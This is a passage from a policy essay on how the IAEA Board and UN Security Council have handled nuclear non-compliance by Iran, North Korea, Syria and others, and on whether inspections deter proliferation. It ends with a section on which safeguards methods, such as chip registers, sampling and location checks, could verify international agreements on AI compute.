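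The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement made by Britain, France, Germany and the United States when they proposed the latest referral, called reporting a "mandatory obligation". It then listed five meetings, from June 2025 to June 2026, at which the Board had put it off. Reporting is in practice optional if the Board can postpone it for 15 months. The sponsors say they were giving Iran time to change course. Delay also let the Board keep using the threat of a report, because it has little left to threaten a state with after reporting it.

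### What counts as non-compliance

Neither the Statute nor the safeguards agreements define non-compliance. The Agency's glossary gives examples that range from diverting material to breaking record-keeping rules, and it sets no minimum size for a breach. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the Agency, complained in *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* (2009) that the meaning was still uncertain more than 35 years after the Board adopted the model agreement. He asked, among other things, how to tell non-compliance from a minor reporting oversight.

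The size of the violation does not explain the Board's decisions. In 1992 it reported Romania to the Security Council over one small plutonium experiment. In 2004 it chose not to report South Korea, whose scientists had separated several times as much plutonium and also enriched uranium. The Board passed no resolution against Egypt, which had failed to report nuclear work over many years.

South Korea and Egypt both answered inspectors' questions, and their experiments were small. Libya had gone much further and bought drawings of a bomb, but by the time its case reached the Board in March 2004, it was handing everything over. The Board still found Libya in non-compliance, by consensus, but praised it for disarming and reported the matter to the Security Council "for information purposes only". Six weeks later, the Council issued a statement welcoming Libya's decision. Syria, by contrast,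 had refused for three years to explain the building that Israel bombed.

The timing of the finding against Iran is harder to explain by the facts of the case. In his November 2003 report on Iran's secret work, ElBaradei wrote of "failures" and "breaches" but left the word "non-compliance" to the Board, which did not use it for almost two years. During that time Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which had suspended enrichment. Iran restarted a uranium conversion plant in August 2005, and seven weeks later the Board found Iran in non-compliance, mostly for breaches the Board had known about since 2003.

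Cooperation after discovery therefore seems to have mattered more than the original offence. A less flattering explanation is that South Korea and Egypt were partners of the United States. Libya's case counts against this, because it had been an American enemy for decades, though it had just made a deal with Washington. No uncooperative American ally has come before the Board, so the cases don't show which explanation is right. Leniency had a drawback either way. Goldschmidt noted that Iran tried to exploit the inconsistencies between its case and those of Libya, South Korea and Egypt.

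### How the Board has voted

| Date | State | Decision | For–against–abstaining | Voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1993 | North Korea | Non-compliance, report to the Council | 28–2–4 | China, Libya |
| February 2003 | North Korea | Further non-compliance, report to the Council | 31–0–2 | None |
| September 2005 | Iran | Non-compliance | 22–1–12 | Venezuela |
| February 2006 | Iran | Report to the Council | 27–3–5 | Cuba, Syria, Venezuela |
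| June 2011 | Syria | Non-compliance, report to the Council | 17–6–11 | Russia, China and four others |
| June 2025 | Iran | Non-compliance | 19–3–11 | Russia, China, Burkina Faso |
| November 2025 | Iran | Demand for reports on its uranium | 19–3–12 | Russia, China, Niger |
| June 2026 | Iran | Non-compliance reaffirmed | 21–3–10 | Russia, China, Niger |
| September 2026 | Iran | Report to the Council | 23–3–8 | Russia, China, Niger |

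Some rows add up to fewer than 35 because members were absent or could not vote. In September 2026 one member could not vote because it was behind on its dues, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*.

The Board prefers to decide by consensus, with members negotiating until nobody objects. It adopted all seven of its resolutions on Iran between September 2003 and August 2005 this way. But consensus is a custom, and the Statute requires only a majority of those who vote for or against. When the Board found Syria in non-compliance, only 17 members, fewer than half, voted for the finding. Members' reluctance to call a vote can delay a finding and soften its wording, but a determined majority has always been able to go ahead.

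Iran's foreign ministry said that about half the Board's members had rejected the November 2025 resolution, according to Iran Daily's *Tehran decries IAEA’s ‘illegal’ resolution, vows countermeasures*. Only three countries voted against it, so the ministry's figure counts the 12 abstentions as rejections. Some governments that abstain accept the inspectors' facts but dislike the sponsors' policy. Even so, support for Western resolutions on Iran had clearly weakened. Resolutions calling on Iran to cooperate won 30 votes in June 2022, 20 in June 2024 and 19 in November 2024. Part of the fall is due to turnover on the Board, where about a third of the seats change hands each year. Support then rose to 23 votes by September 2026, although the attacks on Iran had given members a new reason to abstain.

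A resolution can also cause inspectors to lose the access they still have. Two weeks after the Board backed a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, the country gave notice that it would leave the NPT. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol within days of the 2006 referral, removed cameras in the week of the June 2022 vote, and ended the Cairo arrangement on the day of the vote in November 2025. Iran might have done some of this anyway. But Board members who want to wait are often weighing a condemnation that may change nothing against inspections that still produce information.

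### What the Security Council did

| Report to the Council | Its first response | First sanctions over nuclear work |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, April 1993 | Statement of concern, after 7 days | None |
| North Korea, February 2003 | Meeting without result, after 8 weeks | October 2006, after 3 years 8 months and a nuclear test |
| Iran, February 2006 | Statement calling for cooperation, after 53 days | December 2006, after 10 months |
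| Syria, June 2011 | Closed briefing, after 5 weeks | None |
| Iran, September 2026 | Meeting without result, after 48 days | None |

The Council took up each of these reports within eight weeks. Its response depended largely on Russia and China, whose votes in Vienna were usually an early sign of the outcome. Both supported the 2006 report on Iran, which led to sanctions that year, but opposed the reports on Syria and on Iran in 2026.

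North Korea had already announced that it would leave the NPT when the Security Council first considered its case. The Council's resolution of May 1993 only asked it to reconsider, and China still abstained. North Korea "suspended" its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. A year later it unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon too fast for inspectors to set aside the rods that could have shown how much plutonium the reactor had made. The Board then cut off most technical aid to North Korea, which left the Agency three days later.

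The Agreed Framework, which North Korea and the United States signed in October 1994, ended that crisis. North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, and agency inspectors monitored the freeze on site for eight years. The freeze collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secret enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that only one day of its 1993 withdrawal notice remained.

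The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003. China voted for the report but then resisted any action in the Council, which could not agree even on a statement. North Korea extracted plutonium from its stored fuel and tested a bomb on 9 October 2006. The Council unanimously imposed sanctions five days later. North Korea has carried out five more tests since. In 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions.

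The Council moved faster against Iran. It passed six resolutions between July 2006 and June 2010, and four of them imposed or tightened sanctions, mainly on nuclear and missile trade, arms, and named people and companies. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, but Iran continued. It had 164 centrifuges running together in early 2006 and had installed about 19,000 by 2013. American and European sanctions on oil and banking probably did more to bring Iran to the 2015 deal, though the Council's resolutions made it easier for other countries to cooperate with those sanctions.

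### Sanctions that Russia and China do not recognise

When the Council endorsed the 2015 deal in resolution 2231, it lifted its sanctions and created an unusual "snapback" procedure for restoring them. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them off. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so ensure that the sanctions returned.

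France, Germany and Britain made their complaint in August 2025. On 26 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for a draft to extend the sanctions relief, while nine countries voted against it and two abstained (United Nations, 2025). The sanctions returned that weekend.

Russia and China do not accept that the old sanctions returned. At a later Council meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, China argued that resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council had finished with the matter. Iran made the same point in a letter of 2 December 2026, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*, and added that the Agency's Director General no longer had any basis for reporting under the resolution. The resolution does contain that expiry date, but another paragraph cancels it if the old sanctions have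 already returned. The dispute therefore depends on whether the three European governments were entitled to bring them back. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that China traces the problem to the American withdrawal from the deal.

In June 2026 the Security Council voted on whether to hold a meeting about Iran. Eleven members voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and two abstained. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so the meeting went ahead. According to the United Nations' record, Liberia's delegate complained at the meeting that the Council was letting "procedural disagreement" become "a substitute for action".

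On 17 September, eight days after the Board's referral, the United States asked the Council to extend UN monitoring of the Iran sanctions. The vote was again 11 to 2 with two abstentions, but because this was a matter of substance, the votes against by Russia and China vetoed the draft (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*).

The Council discussed the referral itself on 27 October, after a third vote of 11–2–2 to open the meeting, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Grossi asked for access to Iran's uranium. According to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*, Iran's representative said the meeting showed an "established double standard" that shielded the aggressor. No resolution has followed. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)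 had predicted this because Russia and China had joined Iran in declaring that the referral had no legal basis.

The Security Council never publicly debated Syria's safeguards case. It held one closed briefing, in July 2011, where Russia and China saw no threat to peace because the building no longer existed. The Council issued no statement or resolution.

Goldschmidt proposed a way around this problem in a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Harvard. The Council would pass a general resolution before anyone knew which state it would apply to. Any state the Board later found in non-compliance would have to give inspectors wider access under a temporary protocol. The idea is sensible because governments accept a rule more easily when no friendly state is accused of a violation, but the Council has never adopted it. The experience with snapback also suggests that the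 proposal has limits. Snapback got past the veto, as its drafters intended, but two of the five permanent members still refuse to apply the sanctions.

### Is the Agency a political tool?

The U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) called the November 2025 resolution "technical, apolitical". Iran's ambassador called the 2026 referral a "political tool", according to The Times of Israel. The American description is hard to accept because the Board consists of governments, which consider their own interests when deciding whether and when to condemn a state. A more serious question is whether the Agency's staff also adjust their findings to suit a government.

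American pressure on Directors General is well documented. After ElBaradei contradicted the case for war in Iraq, the Bush administration tried to prevent his third term. The Washington Post reported in December 2004 that American officials had intercepted dozens of his calls with Iranian diplomats and searched them for material to use against him. The campaign failed for lack of support, and the Board reappointed him in June 2005. In 2006 the Agency protested to a committee of the US Congress about a staff report claiming that Iran was enriching uranium to weapons grade, when inspectors had measured enrichment of 3.6 per cent.

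The written record looks worse for his successor, Amano. In an October 2009 cable that WikiLeaks later published, American diplomats in Vienna wrote that Amano had told their ambassador he was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", including Iran. According to the cable, he also said he would need to make concessions to developing countries, which wanted him to be fair-minded and independent. He had just won a close election with American support, and diplomats like to report success, so the wording may exaggerate his promise, but the remark is still alarming from the head of an inspectorate.

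Amano's conduct in office is better evidence. In November 2011 he published a detailed account of Iran's suspected weapons work, which ElBaradei had been reluctant to do, and critics saw Washington's influence in the decision. The documents that Israel stole in 2018 supported much of that account. But while President Trump was denouncing the 2015 deal, Amano kept reporting that Iran was observing its main limits. He would hardly have done that if he took orders from Washington. Amano may have been more willing than ElBaradei to publish what the United States wanted published, but nobody has shown that he falsified a finding.

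Some of Iran's complaints are weak. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said the supposed violations resulted from the attacks, but the Board made its finding the day before the attacks began. In its resolution (IAEA, 2025), the Board cited failures going back to 2019, including the "sanitizing" of locations inspectors wanted to examine. Mehr News Agency's *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG's "flawed resolutions"* quotes Iran's mission in Vienna calling the Board's findings "ultra vires", meaning beyond its powers, but the Statute gives the Board the power to make them.

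Iran has a stronger case when it objects to what the Board leaves out. In its June 2026 resolution, the Board regretted that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's uranium for a year, but it did not mention that the plants had been bombed. The United States, which did some of the bombing, helped write the resolution and voted on it. The omission was the Board's, since Grossi's own reports describe the attacks and their effect on inspections.

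Syria provides an unusually clear test of the staff's work because its new government had no reason to protect the old one. Russia and China voted against the finding in 2011, but in 2026 the new government showed inspectors the reactor's fuel.

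## Have safeguards kept states from building nuclear weapons?

The cases that came before the Board involved governments that tried to cheat. Other governments may have dropped the idea of building a bomb because they expected inspectors to catch them, and a list of known violations cannot include these governments. Any estimate of how many there were depends on what would have happened without inspections.

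### Kennedy's forecast

At a news conference in March 1963, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). There were four at the time. There are now nine: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

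Fewer countries built nuclear weapons than Kennedy forecast, but that is weak evidence that the NPT and its inspectors stopped them, as the treaty's supporters often claim. Kennedy was arguing for a treaty, so he had reason to stress the danger, and many countries that could have built a bomb had never decided to. The dates also fit that explanation poorly. Only about seven countries had built or tested a nuclear device by 1975, two years before the comprehensive safeguards agreements for West Germany, Italy and Japan took effect. As late as 1995, only 55 per cent of NPT members had such an agreement in force, according to *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* (Kaplow, 2014). Most of the others had no nuclear industry and could hardly have built a bomb anyway.

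In *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay for the American think tank CSIS, Danny Bressler (2021) makes the narrower claim that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards. That is true as far as anyone knows, although North Korea was a member of the treaty when it separated its first plutonium.

### What a would-be cheat has to weigh

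Inspectors cannot physically stop a country from building a bomb. Hans Blix described the aim of safeguards as deterring diversion through "the risk of detection" (quoted in Peh and Park, 2026, *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*). How well this works depends on what happens after detection.

Suppose that a bomb is worth V to a government, and that the government will lose C if other countries stop its programme and punish it. Let p be the chance that somebody catches it before the bomb is ready, and q the chance that other countries then act firmly enough to stop it. The programme fails only if both things happen, which has a probability of p × q, so the government can expect

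*(1 − pq) × V − pq × C*

The government does better to hold back if the result is negative, which happens when pq is larger than V ÷ (V + C). The numbers below are invented, and C is 300 in every row.

| Government | Value of a bomb | Chance of being caught in time | Chance that others act | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a rival | 100 | 30% | 90% | −8, holds back |
| Has a rival | 100 | 90% | 20% | +28, builds |
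| Fears invasion | 900 | 90% | 80% | +36, builds |
| Has no serious enemy | 5 | 5% | 50% | −3, holds back |

The first two governments want a bomb equally. Inspectors are three times as likely to catch the second, but it goes ahead because it expects to escape punishment if caught. The government that fears invasion goes ahead even though it will probably fail. The one with no serious enemy needs little deterrence. So inspection should make the most difference to countries that have some use for a bomb and a lot to lose.

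Real governments can't look up these probabilities, so they have to estimate them from what happened to other states. The penalties have been uneven. In *Enforcement*, a chapter of his 2022 book on the NPT, Kaplow shows that the more non-proliferation agreements a violator belongs to, the less likely it is to face costly punishment. He thinks other governments treat membership as a sign of the violator's intentions, and so of whether punishment is worth the trouble.

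A government that has been caught can also back down, which the simple model leaves out. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that a government is more likely to back down if it can deny ever breaking the rules, because its leaders then lose less face. Most nuclear equipment has a civil use, which makes denial easier. If he is right, a blunt finding by the Board may sometimes make it harder for a state to return to compliance, though a vague one gives other countries less reason to apply pressure.

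Peh and Park prefer to judge the NPT and the Agency by whether they expose violations, since neither can punish them. By that standard they count North Korea up to 2003 as a case where the system worked, because inspectors' evidence led to action at the United Nations and to the Agreed Framework. They also accept that it failed in Iraq before 1991. This is a fairer way to assess inspectors, but it doesn't measure whether safeguards keep states from building nuclear weapons, and North Korea now has them.

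### Comparing members with non-members

Researchers have tried to measure the NPT's effect by comparing members with non-members. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* lists 13 such statistical studies. Six linked membership with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

It is hard to measure how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty restrains countries, mainly because they choose whether to join. Some members never wanted nuclear weapons, so they gave up nothing by signing. Others wanted them but gave in to pressure from allies. In a third group, a new government came to regret its predecessor's signature but found that leaving would attract too much attention. The treaty restrains only the second and third groups, but the data don't distinguish among the three, and a government that wants a bomb has every reason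 to pretend it doesn't. Assigning countries to the treaty at random would ideally separate the treaty's effect from their reasons for joining.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu came closest to this in 2016. They used each country's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify the NPT in a given year. They then matched members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join, and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. CSIS gives their estimates as 6.65 per cent a year for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

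Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. Two countries may have the same income, rivals and alliances while only one has a president who privately wants a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledged this, and their test showed that such a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their result. Their study is good evidence that the treaty restrained some of its members, though the true effect may well be smaller than six to one.

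In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue instead that the United States and the Soviet Union ran the nonproliferation regime somewhat like a cartel. Each had learned from experience that nuclear-armed allies were hard to manage, so they cooperated to coerce countries that refused to join or comply. They could do this only because most countries complied voluntarily in return for benefits. A data set of how the superpowers reacted to hold-outs and violators supports the theory, and Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation.

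In 1977, for example, a Soviet satellite spotted a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. Moscow told Washington, and pressure from both helped prevent a test, but South Africa went on to build bombs. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the split between the great powers over Iran threatens the nonproliferation regime more than any weakness in the inspectors' instruments does.

### Does inspection itself make a difference?

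Both of these studies are about the NPT as a whole, which combines inspection with a legal promise, help with civil technology and the threat of punishment. Kaplow's 2014 paper comes closer to isolating the effect of inspection. He used yearly data on each NPT member, excluding the five nuclear-weapon states, from 1968 to 2010 to study what predicted whether a member was seeking a bomb.

His main finding is that the odds of any given treaty member seeking a bomb roughly doubled for each additional member that was seeking one compared with three years earlier. This held after he adjusted for wealth, wars, rivals, alliances and type of government. He also found that members were less likely to seek a bomb in years when more of them were under full inspection, and more likely to do so when more of them had small quantities protocols, which at the time kept inspectors out.

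The first result is more convincing than the second. Taken literally, Kaplow's figures mean that a rise of one percentage point in the share of members under full inspection cuts the odds by about 35 per cent. A rise of ten points would cut them by 99 per cent, which is implausible. Small quantities protocols have an almost equal effect in the opposite direction, so if both shares rise by one point, the odds fall by only 5 per cent. The two shares are closely linked in the data, and statistical models often produce inflated and opposite effects when two variables are hard to separate.

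Each share is also the same for every country in a given year. Kaplow's fullest models have 4,774 observations but at most 43 different values for inspection coverage, one for each year. Anything else that changed over the same period, such as the end of the Cold War, could produce the same pattern.

Kaplow points out that governments tightened inspections after they discovered violations, much as cities hire more police when crime rises. That would make inspections look less effective than they are.

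He also found that the treaty's recent record made no significant difference to members' behaviour when fewer than a quarter of them allowed full inspections, but could have a large effect above that level. This makes sense, because a year without discovered violations offers little reassurance if few members were open to full inspection.

### Reassuring the neighbours

Inspection can also help a country that doesn't intend to cheat, by letting it prove this to its neighbours. Kaplow recounts that in 1962 the UN Secretary-General asked governments under what conditions they would give up the right to develop nuclear weapons. Most of the 62 that answered said they would give it up only if their neighbours did too.

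Suppose that five neighbouring countries would all prefer a region without nuclear weapons. The second will build a bomb if it believes that one other country is building one, the third if it believes that two are, and so on. A false rumour that the first country is building a bomb would then lead the second to build one, then the third, until all five are building bombs that none of them wanted. Inspectors can stop this at the start if they can show that the rumour is false. Kaplow calls such information "a double-edged sword", and a report that the rumour is true could set off the same chain.

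*Compliance*, another chapter of Kaplow's book (2022), uses Japan as an example. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, Japanese officials secretly studied whether to build a bomb. They warned the United States that further tests by India or others could push Japan towards its own deterrent. Japan stayed under American protection and eventually ratified the NPT. It reconsidered in 1994–95 and again decided against a bomb, partly because of the harm a breakdown of the treaty could do.

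Argentina and Brazil are the best-known case of two rivals reassuring each other. Both began weapons efforts in the 1970s under military governments and built enrichment plants that no outsider inspected. Neither belonged to the NPT, and doubts that the treaty would work seem to have been one of their motives.

The change began when civilian presidents took office in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. In 1987 and 1988 they visited each other's enrichment plants. In 1991 the two countries renounced nuclear explosives and set up ABACC to inspect each other's plants. Under a four-party agreement that took effect in 1994, the IAEA also inspects the plants and draws its own conclusions. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

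Argentina and Brazil had begun to trust each other before the inspections started, so the inspections quite possibly never prevented a bomb. Brazil may not have had much use for one. Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, its navy minister from 1979 to 1984, said that building one "would be stupid" because the country faced no threats (quoted in Debs and Monteiro 2016, *Nuclear Politics*). But inspections continue when presidents leave office. Argentina has not revived its weapons effort in response to Brazil's centrifuges and submarine project, which would have given it much more reason to worry without inspections.

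### Other reasons to do without a bomb

Alliances probably restrained several of the most capable countries, including Germany, Japan and South Korea, which the United States has promised to defend. Kaplow's models seem to contradict this, since NPT members with a nuclear-armed ally had about ten times the odds of seeking a bomb as members without one. This is probably because being in danger leads countries both to obtain such promises and to want a bomb.

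Export controls make a weapons programme slower and more expensive, but they may stop fewer countries than their designers hoped. In a 2014 article, R. Scott Kemp of MIT examined centrifuge development in about twenty countries and concluded that small teams had often succeeded with modest resources and little foreign help, and that many more countries could now do the same. If so, most of the countries without a bomb have chosen not to build one. Cost is not much of a barrier either, since Pakistan and North Korea both built bombs while poor.

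The threat of American sanctions may also have kept states from building nuclear weapons. Reviewers of Nicholas Miller's book on the subject, in a roundtable by the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, point out that it is very hard to observe whether sanctions work. Leaders who expect sanctions may never start a weapons programme, so nobody sees the threat succeed. Governments impose sanctions on the leaders whom the threat has already failed to deter. The same is true of inspections, so a list of caught violators makes both sanctions and inspections look less effective than they are.

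Domestic politics matters too. In Kaplow's models, more democratic members were less likely to seek a bomb. Other political scientists stress that leaders who depend on foreign trade and investment have more to lose from becoming outcasts.

Kaplow counts nine countries that sought nuclear weapons while members of the NPT, including North Korea, which succeeded. War ended Iraq's programme, and an Israeli air strike ended Syria's. American pressure stopped South Korea and Taiwan. Libya gave up its programme in a deal with the United States and Britain, Romania's ended with its revolution, and Yugoslavia gave up on its own.

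Iran, the ninth, is the strongest evidence for inspection. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, mainly because of the scrutiny and pressure that followed the exposure of its secret nuclear plants. Inspectors provided much of that scrutiny, though an exile group had named the sites and American troops had just invaded neighboring Iraq.

The countries that stopped earlier are harder to assess. More than 30 countries have explored the idea of nuclear weapons, and ten, including South Africa, have built them. Inspections could have helped to stop the other 20 or so, as well as any countries they discouraged from considering a bomb at all. But several of those 20, such as Sweden, gave up before comprehensive inspections began.

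The evidence is not enough to determine what percentage of the credit inspections deserve. In Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the former American official Robert Einhorn credits a combination of the norm against proliferation, export controls, the Agency's monitoring and the threat of sanctions. It may be impossible to separate their effects, because the deterrence model multiplies detection by punishment, so neither has its own share of the result.

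Inspection's most plausible effect was to make declared plants a risky source of bomb material. This probably helps explain why most governments that wanted a bomb built secret plants instead, which took years and gave other countries time to discover them.

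## Which safeguards methods could verify rules on AI?

Every nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, and safeguards depend on inspectors being able to measure them. Researchers who want to verify rules on AI have looked for a similar ingredient that inspectors could count, and most have chosen chips. Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips that work together for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares these chips with the other things a developer needs. Datasets and algorithms take up almost no space, and electricity and water have many other uses. High-end AI chips have few other uses, and developers need enough of them to fill large buildings.

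### Uranium and chips compared

| Property | Uranium and plutonium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Often a powder, liquid or gas, which inspectors have to weigh and sample | Separate items with serial numbers |
| Suppliers | Mines in more than a dozen countries | A few designers, and one Taiwanese company that makes most of the best chips |
| Visibility | A small enrichment plant looks like any light industrial building | 100,000 chips need about 140 megawatts, but 1,000 need only 1.4 |
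| What a measurement reveals | Enrichment, and sometimes origin and age | Type and condition, but not what the chip has computed |
| Useful life | Tens of thousands of years or more | A few years, until newer chips outclass it |

Chips are much easier to count than plutonium, because a count of 100,000 chips should come to exactly 100,000, without the measurement errors of a plutonium plant. They are also easier to track, because inspectors at a handful of factories could record each chip before the maker sold it. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia, the leading designer, shipped half a million of its H100 chips in 2023 and three or four times as many in 2024. Most of the world's AI computing power is in two countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites figures that put about three-quarters of the capacity in large clusters in the United States and about 15 per cent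 in China.

The biggest data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power. One that draws 140 megawatts uses as much as roughly 100,000 American homes. A 1.4-megawatt data centre would not stand out in this way, because many ordinary factories use that much power.

Inspectors can learn less about past use from chips than from uranium. A particle of uranium collected on a cotton cloth can show, years later, that a plant exceeded its declared enrichment level. A chip that has just run a forbidden calculation looks the same as one that has run only permitted ones.

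### Models that anyone can copy

Material accounting fails completely for the product of all this computing, a trained model. If someone takes a kilogram of uranium from a fuel factory, the closing stock is a kilogram short, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so the accounts still balance. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training. At two bytes each, a trillion weights fit on a two-terabyte drive, which Baker and colleagues price at about $90.

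Many developers publish their AI models' weights for anyone to download, and no inspector could trace every copy. By 2025, according to Gomes, the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and people can run the smaller ones on ordinary computers. Users can also alter the models. Gomes cites an experiment in which less than 20 cents' worth of further training weakened a model's safeguards.

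A rule meant to keep a dangerous model out of circulation therefore has to take effect while the developer still holds the only copies. Chips remain relevant after copies spread, because serving a large model to millions of users takes thousands of them. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to large-scale training and use, and they concede that an advanced model might be dangerous even on a small scale. Encryption that lets only approved chips run a model would be the closest equivalent to a seal. It would not restrict copies already in circulation, and it would require chips more secure than today's.

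### The Agency's tools and their AI counterparts

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries. She judged how complex each counterpart would be, whether it would need several governments, who would be willing to adopt it and how soon it could start.

Baker and colleagues began with the Agency's distinction between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. They turned this into four checks: whether the declared computing happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether anyone has a hidden cluster. A violator needs to evade only one of these checks, so a careful violator would choose the weakest. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation with three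 of the checks and a 30 per cent chance with the fourth, the system's real chance of detection would be about 30 per cent.

| Agency tool | AI counterpart | Readiness | What it would prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Register of chips and owners | Easy to compile, but no international body can demand it | Which chips the owners declare |
| Random checks | Checks of serial numbers | Ready once a register exists | That few listed chips are missing |
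| Seals and cameras | Tamper-evident cabinets and cameras | Cameras ready, cabinets need work | That nobody has moved or altered the chips |
| Open sources | Database of publications, trade data and satellite images | Ready | Where large sites probably are |
| Remote monitoring | Location checks, sensors, network taps and logs | Mostly early designs | Where chips are and, at best, what they compute |
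| On-site inspection | Visits to data centres, chip factories and developers | Ready for counting | What is in the building that day |

Krawec's equivalent of the Agency's inventory is a confidential report of all the hardware in a data centre, from chips to cooling systems. Companies already know what hardware they own, and she rates the report's feasibility as low only because it needs an authority that can compel them to disclose it.

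Counting existing chips is harder. A fuel factory's accounts start from a measured inventory, but millions of AI chips are already in use and no international register lists them. Gomes describes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips under false shipping papers, or more than 5,000 chips at about $30,000 each. American prosecutors had broken it up by December 2025. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of new chips from the factory until they are destroyed, and think inspectors could perhaps trace many of the older ones.

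### Checking a cluster of 100,000 chips

Once inspectors have a list, they can use the same sampling formula for chips as for containers of plutonium. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips in one cluster, and inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of noticing that some are missing.

| Chips missing | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 300 |
| 100 | about 2,950 |
| 10 | about 25,900 |

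At five minutes each, the checks in the first row would take 25 hours and those in the second about 250. The number of checks also grows with the size of the list. If the 1,000 chips could be missing from anywhere in a country with 4 million, inspectors would need about 12,000 checks.

The smallest shortfall worth looking for depends on what the missing chips could do. The size of a training run is measured by its compute, the total number of basic calculations, called floating-point operations (FLOP), that its chips perform. An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. A thousand H100s would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in a former US executive order, while the full cluster would need 29 days.

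By sampling more chips, inspectors would learn that nearly all the listed chips were in the building. They still would not learn what they most want to know, which is whether the company had others elsewhere and what any of the chips were computing. A company could pass the inspection with every listed chip accounted for while using all of them for a forbidden training run.

### Cameras, public information and people

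Data centres already have security cameras, and inspectors could add tamper-evident ones like those the IAEA uses. They could also compare the building with its drawings during construction, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear plants. Baker and colleagues say that tamper-proof server cabinets still need research.

A gap in the record would do more damage at a data centre than at a uranium store. Inspectors can measure uranium again after a gap, but recounting chips would not show what the chips had computed in the meantime. A gap of 29 days would be long enough for the 100,000-chip cluster to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP.

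*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to power down chips whenever existing methods could not give enough assurance about their use. Inspectors or approved devices would confirm that the chips stayed off. A shutdown is simple to verify but very expensive for the owners, so it suits only governments prepared to halt a lot of AI work.

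Of the three tools that Krawec discusses in detail, she gives the highest rating to a public database of AI news, research papers, patents, company announcements and shipping data. The Agency's internal database collects new material twice a day and tags it by country and facility. Software ranks each item's relevance, and analysts confirm or discard it. Researchers could build an AI version without permission from any government or company. But Krawec rates the tools on how easy they would be to build, not on how much they would prove. A database could show inspectors where to look, as published papers led the Agency to Egypt's unreported experiments. She gives the middle rating to voluntary reports by developers, which reveal only what a company chooses to share.

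Governments could gather further clues without the suspected country's consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes using infrared satellite images, electricity data, and customs and financial records to look for undeclared data centres. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and financial audits as supplements, because a determined state could evade them.

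People may be a better source of evidence. A defector, an exile group and intelligence services exposed most of the large secret nuclear plants. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as three of their six layers of verification, and consider whistleblower programmes relatively ready to use. Many people could notice a violation, since the papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, but that number may fall as AI takes over more of the engineering. The three layers are also less independent than they look, because a state that can frighten its engineers out of reporting a violation can probably coach them for interviews too.

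### Monitoring chips while they run

The other three layers are technical and are meant to show what the chips compute. A simpler remote check shows only where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as novel but not invasive, whereas it classes on-site inspection as established but invasive.

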